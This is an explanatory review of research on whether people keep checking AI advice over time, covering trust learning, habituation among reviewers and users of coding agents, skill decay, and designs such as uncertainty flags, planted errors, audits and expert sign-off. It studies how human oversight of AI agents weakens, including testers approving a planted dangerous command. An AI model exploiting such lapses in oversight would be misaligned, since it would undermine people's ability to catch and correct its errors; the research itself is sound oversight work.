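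Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 62 to 86 percent when the AI's confidence matched how often it was right. It rose just as high when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. When the AI was more often wrong at higher confidence, accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 percent, and 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which *c* is the confidence the AI reports and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right:

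log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how much attention they pay to the AI's confidence. At the start, the average participant thought that an AI reporting 50 percent confidence would be right about 65 percent of the time, another sign that trust starts high. After each answer, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference.

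If someone expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time, a right answer is a surprise of 0.1 and a wrong one is a surprise of 0.9. If they learn equally fast from both, one error lowers *b* nine times as much as one right answer raises it. This would explain why Jones and colleagues' participants lost trust more easily than they gained it. Without feedback, users have no outcome to compare with *v*, so the model predicts that they won't learn. That fits the second experiment's results, although Li and Steyvers didn't test this prediction, because they gave everyone feedback.

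*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning without feedback when an AI told people only "over 21" or "under 21". But people in that study tended to stick to their own view, while most of Jones and colleagues' students without feedback changed their minds when they were unsure. The arguments may again explain the difference, since a bare recommendation is more like the one-line hint.

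Learning from feedback would take much longer with an AI that is usually right. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. If the AI had been wrong only one time in 20, they would have needed about 500 trials to see as many. A chatbot user who asks ten questions a day would take 50 days to ask 500 questions, and would have to find out the right answer every time.

People who learn of a mistake may also stop using the adviser instead of becoming more selective about its advice. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants found out whether a chatbot's answer had been right and then rated their willingness to use it again. The average rating was 3.6 after a right answer and 1.8 after a wrong one. Labels estimating how factual each answer was did not significantly change these ratings. The coffee farmers similarly answered fewer calls after a false alarm, but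 the chatbot ratings measure only what people said they would do. Many of the students in Jones and colleagues' study kept following an adviser after four mistakes, but they had no other source to turn to.

### Following advice without a chance to check

Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded 25 people who admitted doing so, which means their experiments measure reliance and not checking. A student who followed the always-wrong adviser might have looked the answer up at home. The researchers didn't pay for right answers, so participants had little reason to make an effort. All five conversations took place in one session. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth didn't include a group without feedback, so it is uncertain whether older adults would also fail to notice an always-wrong adviser. No adviser had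 a record between half right and always right, where most real advisers probably fall.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, come closer to measuring whether people check advice. They asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them AI-written plans. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each plan. People saw an on-screen reminder that AI makes mistakes, with advice to consider checking important information.

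People asked for the AI's plan for 81 percent of the events. When they did, 15 percent of their own plans included the missing step, compared with 30 percent when they declined. This suggests that people who took the advice didn't examine it closely, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, because people chose whether to take it. Still, plans written with the advice covered 55 percent of the steps in a model answer, about twice as many as plans written without it.

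Although the AI's plans were missing a step, people who took them became more confident in the AI. In a second study of 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves, but Jones and colleagues found no general rise in reliance without feedback. Both results can be true, because people who already follow most of the advice can become more confident without following it more often.

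## Does checking of AI decline over months of use?

Over months of use, people let AI do more work without approving each step, but it is less certain that they check less overall. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because coding tools record what users approve and when they interrupt.

### Approving each step or watching

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

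Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's stops), and more experienced users in about 9 percent.

The rise in automatic approval may mean less checking, because programmers who use it lose the chance to read each command before it runs and can stop a bad one only after it has started. But Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse the next step.

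If users interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve by hand and at another when approval is automatic, this switch could explain all the extra interruptions only if the two rates were far apart. For the average to rise from 5 to 9 percent while automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, users would have to interrupt 1 percent of the time when approving by hand and 21 percent of the time otherwise. A gap that wide is possible, but harder tasks probably explain some of the rise.

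Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users corrected the agent or added missing technical details in 32 percent, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they correct the agent or add details in only about 3 percent of turns. But some users may test the finished code carefully, which neither measure would capture.

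Users who approve an AI agent's actions by hand may not check them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone proves little, because careful users would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were safe. But Anthropic also showed each of 1,053 hired testers one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

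The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached the most requests. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, if most people approve dangerous commands anyway, turning off manual approval removes less protection than it seems to.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so users who approve its commands without checking them may still read its plans.

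### Reviewers of AI-written code

Anthropic's figures compare users with different amounts of experience, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of submissions in the earlier part of their record and 36.8 percent in the later part. About half of them came to approve a larger share, and 28 percent a smaller share. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between their first tenth of reviews and their last.

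Yu and colleagues interpret this mainly as habituation, meaning reviewers inspected the code less closely as they got used to it. But reviewers also write fewer comments when code has fewer faults. The researchers did not measure the code's quality directly, and companies updated their agents during the year.

The submissions didn't get smaller, so they probably weren't much easier to review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. This contrast could mean that reviewers got used to AI code or that the AI code improved.

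Reviewers approved code from GitHub's Copilot agent 9.1 percentage points more often in their later reviews. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the share of Copilot's submissions that projects accepted stayed flat over time, while the share for another agent, Devin, rose from about 60 to 80 percent. If Copilot's code had improved much, projects should have accepted more of it, so reviewers' higher approval rate may reflect habituation instead. This evidence is weak because the two studies measured approval differently.

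*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of code reviewers, also found a change in their behaviour. Approval rose steadily, with no sudden jumps, but the researchers did not find the decline they had expected in the language of the reviews. Individual reviewers may still have changed abruptly, because average approval would also rise smoothly if they each stopped checking suddenly but at different times.

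Other records show no decline. *Evolving with AI* (2026) examined two years of programmers' activity logs and found no significant change in how often AI users debugged their code, while programmers who didn't use AI debugged less over time. Debugging is an imperfect measure of checking because it includes fixing faults as well as looking for them.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people's conversations with an AI for a month. The share of their conversation that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent. But the share that questioned it also rose, from 12.8 to 17.7 percent after two weeks, then fell to 15.6 percent. People who had stopped caring whether the AI was right would probably question it less, though questioning it isn't strictly checking, because the answer comes from the same adviser.

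### Three surveys in six months

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Each time, participants reported how they solved problems, how they used AI and whether they felt able to check its answers, and they attempted four mathematical problems.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
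|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Felt able to check answers to simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Felt able to check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Felt able to check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Usually thought first, then searched the internet, then asked ChatGPT | 14.3% | 25.7% | 39.1% |

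The study provides little evidence that people check less over time. They became less confident that they could check answers, but the researchers didn't measure how often they checked. Someone who tries to check more answers may even lose confidence after discovering how hard it is. For difficult problems, the fall in confidence between the first and third surveys was equivalent to only about four people in a group of 22. Some participants also left and others joined between surveys, so the change may reflect different people.

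The last row points the other way. By the end, more people reported searching the internet before asking ChatGPT, which gave them something independent to compare its answer with. The survey doesn't show whether they compared the two.

### Choosing not to check and failing to notice

Interviews give a better idea of how people stop checking. For *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), researchers asked 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an answer without checking it carefully. One had checked the AI's work at first, then decided to stop once it was doing well. Another knew that skipping the check was a bad idea and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness.

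Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One user said that, when busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking about the work. Another started checking answers again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. These accounts depend on memory, and someone who never discovered a lapse couldn't have described it. They show that both kinds of lapse happen, but 12 people are too few to show how common either is.

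The same researchers then had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic tests didn't catch. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such mistakes, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking users whether they still check carefully enough may therefore reveal little.

A visible failure seemed to make programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller.

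Among 36 people, those with more experience of AI agents were no worse at catching hidden mistakes. This suggests that months of use had not made them much less careful, although a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in a group this small.

### What else could explain a decline

Users could reasonably check less as models improve, because each check is less likely to catch an error. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

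Users might also learn to give the agent work in which mistakes matter less. Software mistakes are often easy to undo, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public service are irreversible. In the same records, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, so they don't seem to relax only on simple tasks. But these figures don't measure stakes, since a complex task can have low stakes and a single command can delete a database.

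Changed settings are a third possibility. A user who switches on automatic approval once may leave it on for hundreds of sessions, so the rise to 40 percent could come from a few such decisions instead of a gradual loss of care. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so a fall in manual approvals after that date wouldn't mean users had become less careful.

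Finally, careful users may drop out. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the careful users leave, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's experienced users were unusually active. Its figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day.

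Researchers could separate these explanations with the following data:

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Users' checks before and after a model update, and on an unchanged model | Checking falls after updates but stays steady on the unchanged model |
| Lower stakes | A record of what a mistake could damage in each task | Checking stays steady among tasks with the same stakes |
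| Changed settings | The date of each change, and whether the user or the company made it | Checking drops when the setting changes and is steady before and after |
| Careful users leaving | Records of the same people from their first session, including those who quit | No decline among individuals who stay |

Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer with their own earlier record, which largely rules out the last explanation for their results. To test whether users really become less careful, researchers would also have to know how many mistakes the AI made and how many each user caught. If the error rate and the stakes stayed the same but users caught fewer mistakes, none of the four explanations would fully account for the drop.

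Low checking can also develop quickly. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people about an AI tool that reviews research and requires users to approve its work at several stages. After a short interaction with the tool, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

### How reliance could harden

People who stop checking an AI's advice may not start again, because they no longer see the errors that only checks reveal and so keep overestimating its accuracy. Accepting the advice may also become a habit, so that they no longer consider each time whether a check is worthwhile.

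Users could also lose the ability to check. In the earlier invented example, checking an adviser that is wrong 3 percent of the time is worthwhile for a user who catches every error, but not for one who catches only half. A user whose skill fades could therefore stop checking and get even less practice.

Skill seems to help people catch mistakes. In the laboratory part of *Looks Fine to Me*, beginner Python programmers caught 17 percent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. One interviewee said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

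Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. Separately, they describe how people who don't follow the work lose track of what the system is doing. This could happen to a skilled programmer after an hour away from the screen. Reading back through the agent's work might fix it, whereas regaining a lost skill would take practice.

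The clearest experimental evidence comes from people who are still learning. Trattner cites an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, then took an exam without it. They did worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Trattner also cites a study that found a similar decline in performance among doctors who perform colonoscopies. This is closer to the loss of an existing skill, but the study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of a cause.

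Users may also lose contact with other sources. A programmer who stops asking colleagues may no longer know which of them understands a particular system. Checking then takes longer, because the programmer first has to find someone to ask. Similarly, some farmers in Gujarat came to rely less on their own experience after getting a phone advice service.

### A theory of how checking builds skill

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, proposes how checking affects skill when people judge claims with an AI's help and always read a correct explanation afterwards. Simulations support the theory, but no one has yet tested it on people.

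Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who seldom exercise, but the only trial involved trained athletes. Someone who checks whether the trial studied the right people, instead of copying the AI's verdict, practises a rule that they can use on other claims.

In the model, the probability that a person checks is

*q* = *T* + (1 − *T*) × *h*

Here *T* is 1 if the task can't be answered without a check and 0 if the person can copy the AI's verdict. The chance of a voluntary check, *h*, falls as the AI seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and rises with people's confidence in their own judgement.

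Each check adds one unit of practice, whatever prompted it. Reading an explanation without checking adds a much smaller amount, ε. The effect of practice fades with time, but more slowly if the person spreads the checks over several sessions.

In Trattner's simulations, people judged 24 practice claims. Those told that the AI was always right checked 16 percent of the claims, and those told that it sometimes made mistakes checked 40 percent. If an unchecked claim gives a tenth as much practice as a checked one (ε = 0.1, an invented value), the first group gets about 6 units of practice and the second about 11. A group required to check every claim would get 24.

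The main prediction is that warning people about mistakes will make them better at judging new claims without the AI months later, even if the AI never makes a mistake during practice. The warning works only by prompting more checks, so it should make no difference when the task already requires checking. In the simulations, it raised accuracy after 90 days by a median of 2.4 percentage points when people could copy the verdict, and by exactly zero when they had to check. The zero follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence for them.

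The closest rival theory is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. If so, a warning should help a little even when everyone has to check. Trattner simulated versions of this theory in which the extra benefit was only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Ruling out a benefit even as large as 2 points would require about 530 people in each group, so the two theories will be hard to separate.

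Other rival explanations make more distinct predictions. A warning that isn't accompanied by any mistakes should have no effect if people learn only when they see a wrong verdict corrected, or if reading an explanation teaches them as much as checking does. If a warning makes people more suspicious without teaching them anything, they would do better on claims they should reject but worse on claims they should accept.

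Trattner excludes from the theory both everyday use in which mistakes go unnoticed and the loss of skills people already have. The theory may help explain why a new programmer who never checks an AI's code doesn't learn to spot faults, but it doesn't predict that an experienced programmer will forget how to spot them.

### Checking as a routine

Pyae, by contrast, sees checking as an ordinary part of using a chatbot that doesn't depend on distrust. If that is right, people won't necessarily check less as their trust grows. The main evidence is the survey in which trust and double-checking were almost unrelated.

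Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they always verify factual content, 52 percent numbers and 48 percent material for work, but only 37 percent creative ideas. Another 8.5 percent said they rarely verified anything. A person who always checks numbers may keep doing so no matter how many correct ones the chatbot has given.

This fits Hümmer and colleagues' study, in which a growing share of people searched the internet before asking ChatGPT. It fits less well with the interviewee who stopped examining the AI's work once it was doing well. Both patterns probably exist, perhaps in the same person. Someone may look up every figure in a report but let an AI agent run commands without watching it.

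A single survey can't show whether these checking routines last, and someone who has stopped checking without noticing would still report having a routine. Pyae's view would have much stronger support if direct observation showed the same people looking up as many facts after a year as in their first month.

### Where checking is expensive

It is easier to keep checking AI advice when a second source is quick to find. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a shortage of local reference sources can make checking harder. Of the 385 respondents whose answers the researchers could classify, about 43 percent reported infrastructure problems, such as data prices, connections or older devices. About a third reported AI answers that were unreliable, irrelevant to local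 conditions or poorly supported.

Of the people who reported poor answers, 91.5 percent said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8 percent of the others. Getting poor answers may have taught them to check, or people who check more may find more poor answers. Some of the people who most needed to check were in places where checking takes more time and money.

Infrastructure problems had little or no relationship with whether people verified answers. This seems to conflict with the idea that people check less when checking is harder, but the survey asked whether people verified answers and how many sources they used, not how often they checked. A user with little mobile data could check one answer in 20 and still truthfully say yes. People who couldn't afford data may also have stopped using AI, and a survey of AI users would have missed them.

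## What design keeps users checking?

Cheaper mobile data would make checking easier for some users in Kenya and Nigeria, but that may not be enough to keep them checking. In Roth and colleagues' gamble, lowering the cost of a check raised checking far less than adding a bonus that made most checks pay off. Training helped Kenyan farmers who didn't know how to check a seed packet. Most other designs either show users which answers to check or remind them that some are wrong, and few studies of these designs measure checking itself.

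### Flagging doubtful answers

A service that can estimate which of its answers are doubtful can flag them for the user. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and it flags 200 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones. Then 20 percent of the flagged answers are wrong. Ten of the 800 unflagged answers, or 1.25 percent, are still wrong.

In the earlier invented example, a wrong answer cost 1,000 shillings and a check cost 20, so checking was worthwhile when more than 2 percent of answers were wrong. Without flags, the user should check everything. With flags, checking a flagged answer prevents an average loss of 200 shillings, but checking an unflagged one prevents a loss of only 12.50, which is less than the check costs. Checking only the flagged answers costs 4,000 shillings, and the ten remaining errors cost another 10,000. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost 20,000 and catch every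 error. The flags therefore save the user 6,000 shillings, but one answer in 100 is now wrong and unchecked.

Flags may also help users keep checking, because a check of a flagged answer finds an error one time in five. In Roth and colleagues' model, someone who recalls five flagged answers has a 67 percent chance of remembering at least one error, compared with 23 percent for someone who recalls five answers from a service without flags.

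The user may not notice if the flags get worse. If the 200 flagged answers included only 30 of the 50 wrong ones, 2.5 percent of unflagged answers would be wrong, and checking them would be worthwhile again. But a user who checked only flagged answers would find errors in 15 percent of them instead of 20 percent, so the advice would seem to have improved.

The best evidence for uncertainty flags shows only a modest benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, rating the uncertainty of the whole answer helped, but people still used an internet search to check only about half of the wrong answers. Stating a confidence level with every answer doesn't prevent overreliance either. The simulated AI in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did this, but doctors who trusted it highly still accepted about a quarter of its wrong diagnoses.

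General warnings seem to do even less. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Cited sources look more promising, probably because they make checking quicker. Explanations without sources can lead people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail also helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A farmer might learn more from "this app is often wrong about newly arrived pests" than from "this app can make mistakes". But none of the studies in the review compared riskier subjects with safer ones, so it is uncertain how much more people check when they know a subject is risky.

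Users also dislike vague warnings. In a survey for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 1,503 Americans highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices about AI. They reacted badly to general warnings about mistakes and better to guidance on checking results. The survey doesn't show whether the notices they preferred would make them check more.

### Withholding doubtful answers

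A service can hold back a doubtful answer until a better source has checked it, instead of flagging it. Agrawal, Papanai and White (2024), in *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference*, describe an app that does this for Indian cotton farmers. The farmer photographs the bollworms caught in a pest trap, and a model on the phone counts them. In the version the researchers tested, a count of zero means no action, one to seven means caution, and eight or more means spraying.

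The model gives each insect it detects a confidence score, and the app counts the insects twice, once with a lenient cut-off and once with a strict one. If the counts are 11 and 9, both are high enough to justify spraying, so the app advises it. If they are 9 and 6, only the first is high enough, so the app sends the photo to a larger model online. If that model's result is also uncertain, a human expert decides.

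In a test on 2,093 photos, the combined system recommended unnecessary spraying less often than the phone model alone. The main drawback is delay. The phone model answered in under a second, but in a recent season the online model's answer took about seven hours on average, probably because many farmers had unreliable connections. In small trials, users were willing to wait up to 24 hours.

Agrawal and colleagues didn't report whether farmers checked the app's advice, and withholding doubtful answers could make them check less. Suppose the service in the invented example held back its 200 doubtful answers and corrected them all. Its users would then get ten wrong answers in 1,000, or 1 percent. That is below the 2 percent threshold, so they would be right to stop checking. But if the screening later got worse, they would have no flags showing which answers to start checking again.

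### Planted errors

At many airports, software tests security screeners by adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. This is called threat image projection. When a screener spots the planted weapon, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Many countries require such a system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many planted weapons must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

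Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can help people notice real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 students searched displays of letters for a T or an O. Each of these letters appeared in 10 percent of the displays. In one part, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing one of the two letters, into the 150 ordinary ones. This raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary displays from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. The students raised no more false alarms, but they took about 5 percent longer to decide that a display contained neither letter.

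The benefit was narrow. When the researchers planted only one of the two letters in another experiment, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain why. The planted letters drew people's eyes first to similar shapes, but people didn't inspect more of the display. If this applies to advice, a service that planted only wrong doses might help its users catch wrong doses but not advice meant for a different pest.

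There is less public evidence from airports, where detailed performance data are secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners' detection of threats improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't. The planted images also aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them from one European airport, and judged from these ratings that 34 percent were flawed or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65 percent were. Screeners caught 88 percent of the planted weapons at that airport, but some may have learned to recognize fake images instead of weapons.

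Planted errors in AI-assisted work would also have to be hard to find, because a programmer who catches only obvious planted bugs could become overconfident about subtle ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were too basic, and AI models found them easily. Making better ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

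The errors might also have to be frequent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught more hidden mistakes right after a visible failure, but the effect seemed to fade after a single correct task. Anthropic also planted an error in its test with dangerous commands, to measure how carefully people approved an agent's actions. The test doesn't show whether repeating it would have made people more careful.

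The biggest objection to planting errors in farm advice is that the service would knowingly give farmers wrong advice. An airport can reveal the test before the bag moves on, but a phone service would have to reach farmers before they bought or sprayed anything. Coffee farmers in Karnataka answered only 61 percent of forecast calls even after a correct forecast. Planted errors might also drive users away, as false alarms did there. If 50 of 1,000 answers are already wrong and the service plants 50 more, users will see twice as many wrong answers.

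It would be more honest to tell users in advance that some answers are tests. The tests could still work, since airport screeners know they are tested too. Even more safely, the service could use practice questions that nobody will act on, or plant the errors in drafts that staff review before farmers see them.

### Random audits

A random audit involves no deception, because it checks only answers the service would have given anyway. One farmer's audit could take decades to find an error, so the service would have to audit answers across all its users. Suppose it has 1,000 farmers who each ask two questions a year, and it flags a fifth of its 2,000 answers, as in the earlier example. If an agronomist rechecked 160 of the 1,600 unflagged answers at random, they would find two errors a year on average. If the flags missed twice as many errors, the agronomist would find four, and the service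 could easily mistake the increase for chance.

A service with a million farmers asking questions at the same rate could detect the change much sooner, within about a month, even if it audited only one unflagged answer in 100.

Auditing only flagged answers would miss the dangerous errors, which are the unflagged ones. Publishing the audit results would help users decide how much to check, but a service that fears losing users has a reason to withhold bad results. These calculations assume that the agronomist catches every error, and they don't show whether users would read the results or check more after a bad one.

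### Reporting what was right

A service can also tell users, after they decide, whether its advice was right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, this feedback made students less likely to follow a bad adviser but more likely to follow a good adviser's first mistake. Students could use it to judge how good the adviser had been, but not to tell which of its next answers would be wrong.

In farming, the service would first have to find out which advice was right. Asking farmers a week after spraying whether the caterpillars had died would reveal a dose that was too weak but not an overdose, so an agronomist would still have to review the recommendation. Judging advice about seed or fertiliser would be even more expensive. A single harvest is weak evidence, so the service would have to compare many fields where farmers followed the advice with similar fields where they didn't.

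Reporting one outcome at a time could also mislead users, since even a sound forecast sometimes turns out wrong. A longer record helps users see how much one failure should change their expectations. Before the Karnataka service began, Surendra and colleagues told farmers that over six years its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92 percent of the time in one district and 96 percent in another. A farmer who treated the 92 percent record as 23 correct forecasts out of 25 would still expect the service to be right 88 percent of the time after one false alarm. A farmer who had heard only four forecasts, all correct, would expect 80 percent after the same false alarm.

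The researchers didn't test whether hearing the record made farmers more tolerant of errors or more likely to check. A good record could even discourage checking, since a farmer who hears "96 percent" may reasonably decide not to bother.

### Teaching users to read uncertainty

Surendra and colleagues tested whether explaining uncertainty would help farmers cope with wrong forecasts. In randomly chosen villages, farmers whose forecasts included percentages also received six recorded calls, one every two weeks from August to October 2024. The calls explained that an 80 percent chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, and that forecasts are sometimes inaccurate. They also told farmers to combine the forecasts with their own experience and other trustworthy local information, which is close to telling them to check the forecasts.

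The extra calls slightly softened farmers' reaction to errors. When the share of wrong forecasts rose by 10 percentage points, the share of calls answered fell by 9.9 points among farmers who didn't get the extra calls and by 9.2 points among those who did. But farmers who got the extra calls answered about 3 percent fewer forecast calls overall, and fewer of the regular calls about coffee growing. The researchers think these farmers were probably tired of being phoned.

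Farmers' softer reaction to wrong forecasts didn't make up for the answers lost. The extra calls reduced the share of forecast calls answered by an estimated 7.7 percentage points for a farmer whose forecasts were all correct and 0.3 points for one whose forecasts were all wrong, with a net loss at every error rate in between. These estimates cover only whether farmers answered the calls, not what they did with the forecasts. Some who kept listening may have followed the advice and compared the forecast with another source.

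Training farmers before they used the service didn't work much better. PxD, the non-profit that runs the service, reports in *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024) that farmers who had watched a video about probability did better at first in the forecasting games, but their advantage shrank once they met false alarms. The video had no detectable effect on how many forecast calls they later answered. A sentence of explanation inside each forecast might work better, because farmers would hear it when they needed it, without another call.

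Others propose teaching farmers about AI more broadly. In *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue that farmers need to understand the basics of how AI apps work and what their limits are, so that they can question the apps and help design them. The paper reports no test of such training. The experience in Karnataka suggests that any test should continue until farmers have encountered several errors, because an early gain may not last.

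### Expert sign-off

A service can also have an expert check each answer before the user sees it. *Pezego-HITL* describes a system in which a language model drafts pest advice and an extension officer in Ghana approves or edits it. The 36 farmers in the pilot said they trusted AI advice more when they knew an officer had verified it.

The officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions. They made substantive corrections to 19, or 14 percent, and accepted the other 116. Sixteen of the corrections concerned the choice of pesticide or its dose, which a farmer would find hard to judge in the field. This review is an independent check on the AI, but it is done by officers rather than farmers. The survey asked farmers about trust and not about what they did, so it can't show whether they stopped reading labels or asking neighbours.

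Suppose 14 of every 100 drafts are wrong and a farmer checking alone catches half of the errors, so seven get through. If an officer catches 80 percent of the errors and the farmer still checks, between one and two get through. If the farmer relies on the officer and stops checking, about three do. Sign-off can therefore replace the farmer's own check and still let fewer errors through, as long as the officer catches more errors than the farmer would. If the farmer stopped checking and the officer caught only 9 percent of errors, as Huang and colleagues estimated for one clinician, about 13 would get through.

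This could happen because officers, like any other users, face the temptation to stop checking advice that is usually right. They may have been unusually attentive in a training session, and someone who approves six drafts out of seven might read the next hundred less closely. Planting errors in the officers' queue would be one way to test this. If the system removed those drafts before they reached farmers, the test would avoid the main danger of planting errors in live advice.

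Reviewing every draft also takes time that few officers have. The 30 officers in the Ghanaian pilot each supported an average of about 1,480 farmers. If each farmer asked two questions a year and a review took five minutes, an officer would spend almost 250 hours a year on reviews, or about six working weeks.

To save time, the system reuses advice that officers have approved before if the crop, pest and growth stage match and the rest of the case is similar enough. In a simulation of 1,240 questions, it answered about 60 percent this way. No officer reviews the advice again before it is reused, so a farmer could take "officer verified" to mean that an officer had considered their field, when the officer had approved the advice for a different one. An officer's mistake could also reach many farmers before anyone corrected it.

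The app has a button that lets the farmer phone the officer who approved the advice. This makes it easy to ask about a doubtful dose, but the officer has already approved that dose and may simply defend it. A farmer who wants an independent check still has to read the label or ask someone else.

### Friction that varies with trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that adapts to how much people trust it. After each question, people rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong. In another version, people had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. If the rating was below 5, the assistant gave reasons in favour of its answer, because distrustful users also make mistakes. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the correct diagnoses that conflicted with their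 own, compared with 40 percent when their trust was not low.

The clearest figures come from a test in which 60 people answered school science questions with help from a real language model. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

| Outcome | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
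| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Prompts that make users stop and think seem to work better when they don't appear every time. Counter-arguments helped less when people saw them with every answer. When the assistant was overconfident, constant counter-arguments left highly trusting people worse off than no counter-arguments at all. People may stop reading warnings that they see every time.

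The ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. But Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering didn't stop them from missing rare targets. The two results may be consistent, because Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where people had already chosen a different answer from the assistant's. A pause may help people reconsider an answer they have reason to doubt, but not help them notice an error they have missed.

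Neither the pause nor the counter-arguments gave people an independent source to consult. A pause would be more useful with a link to one, so that users could spend the ten seconds starting to check the advice.

Outside the laboratory, the assistant would first have to know how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from each person's past answers and the assistant's, but the best correlation between predicted and reported trust was only about 0.5. The alternative is to ask users after every answer, which would annoy them.

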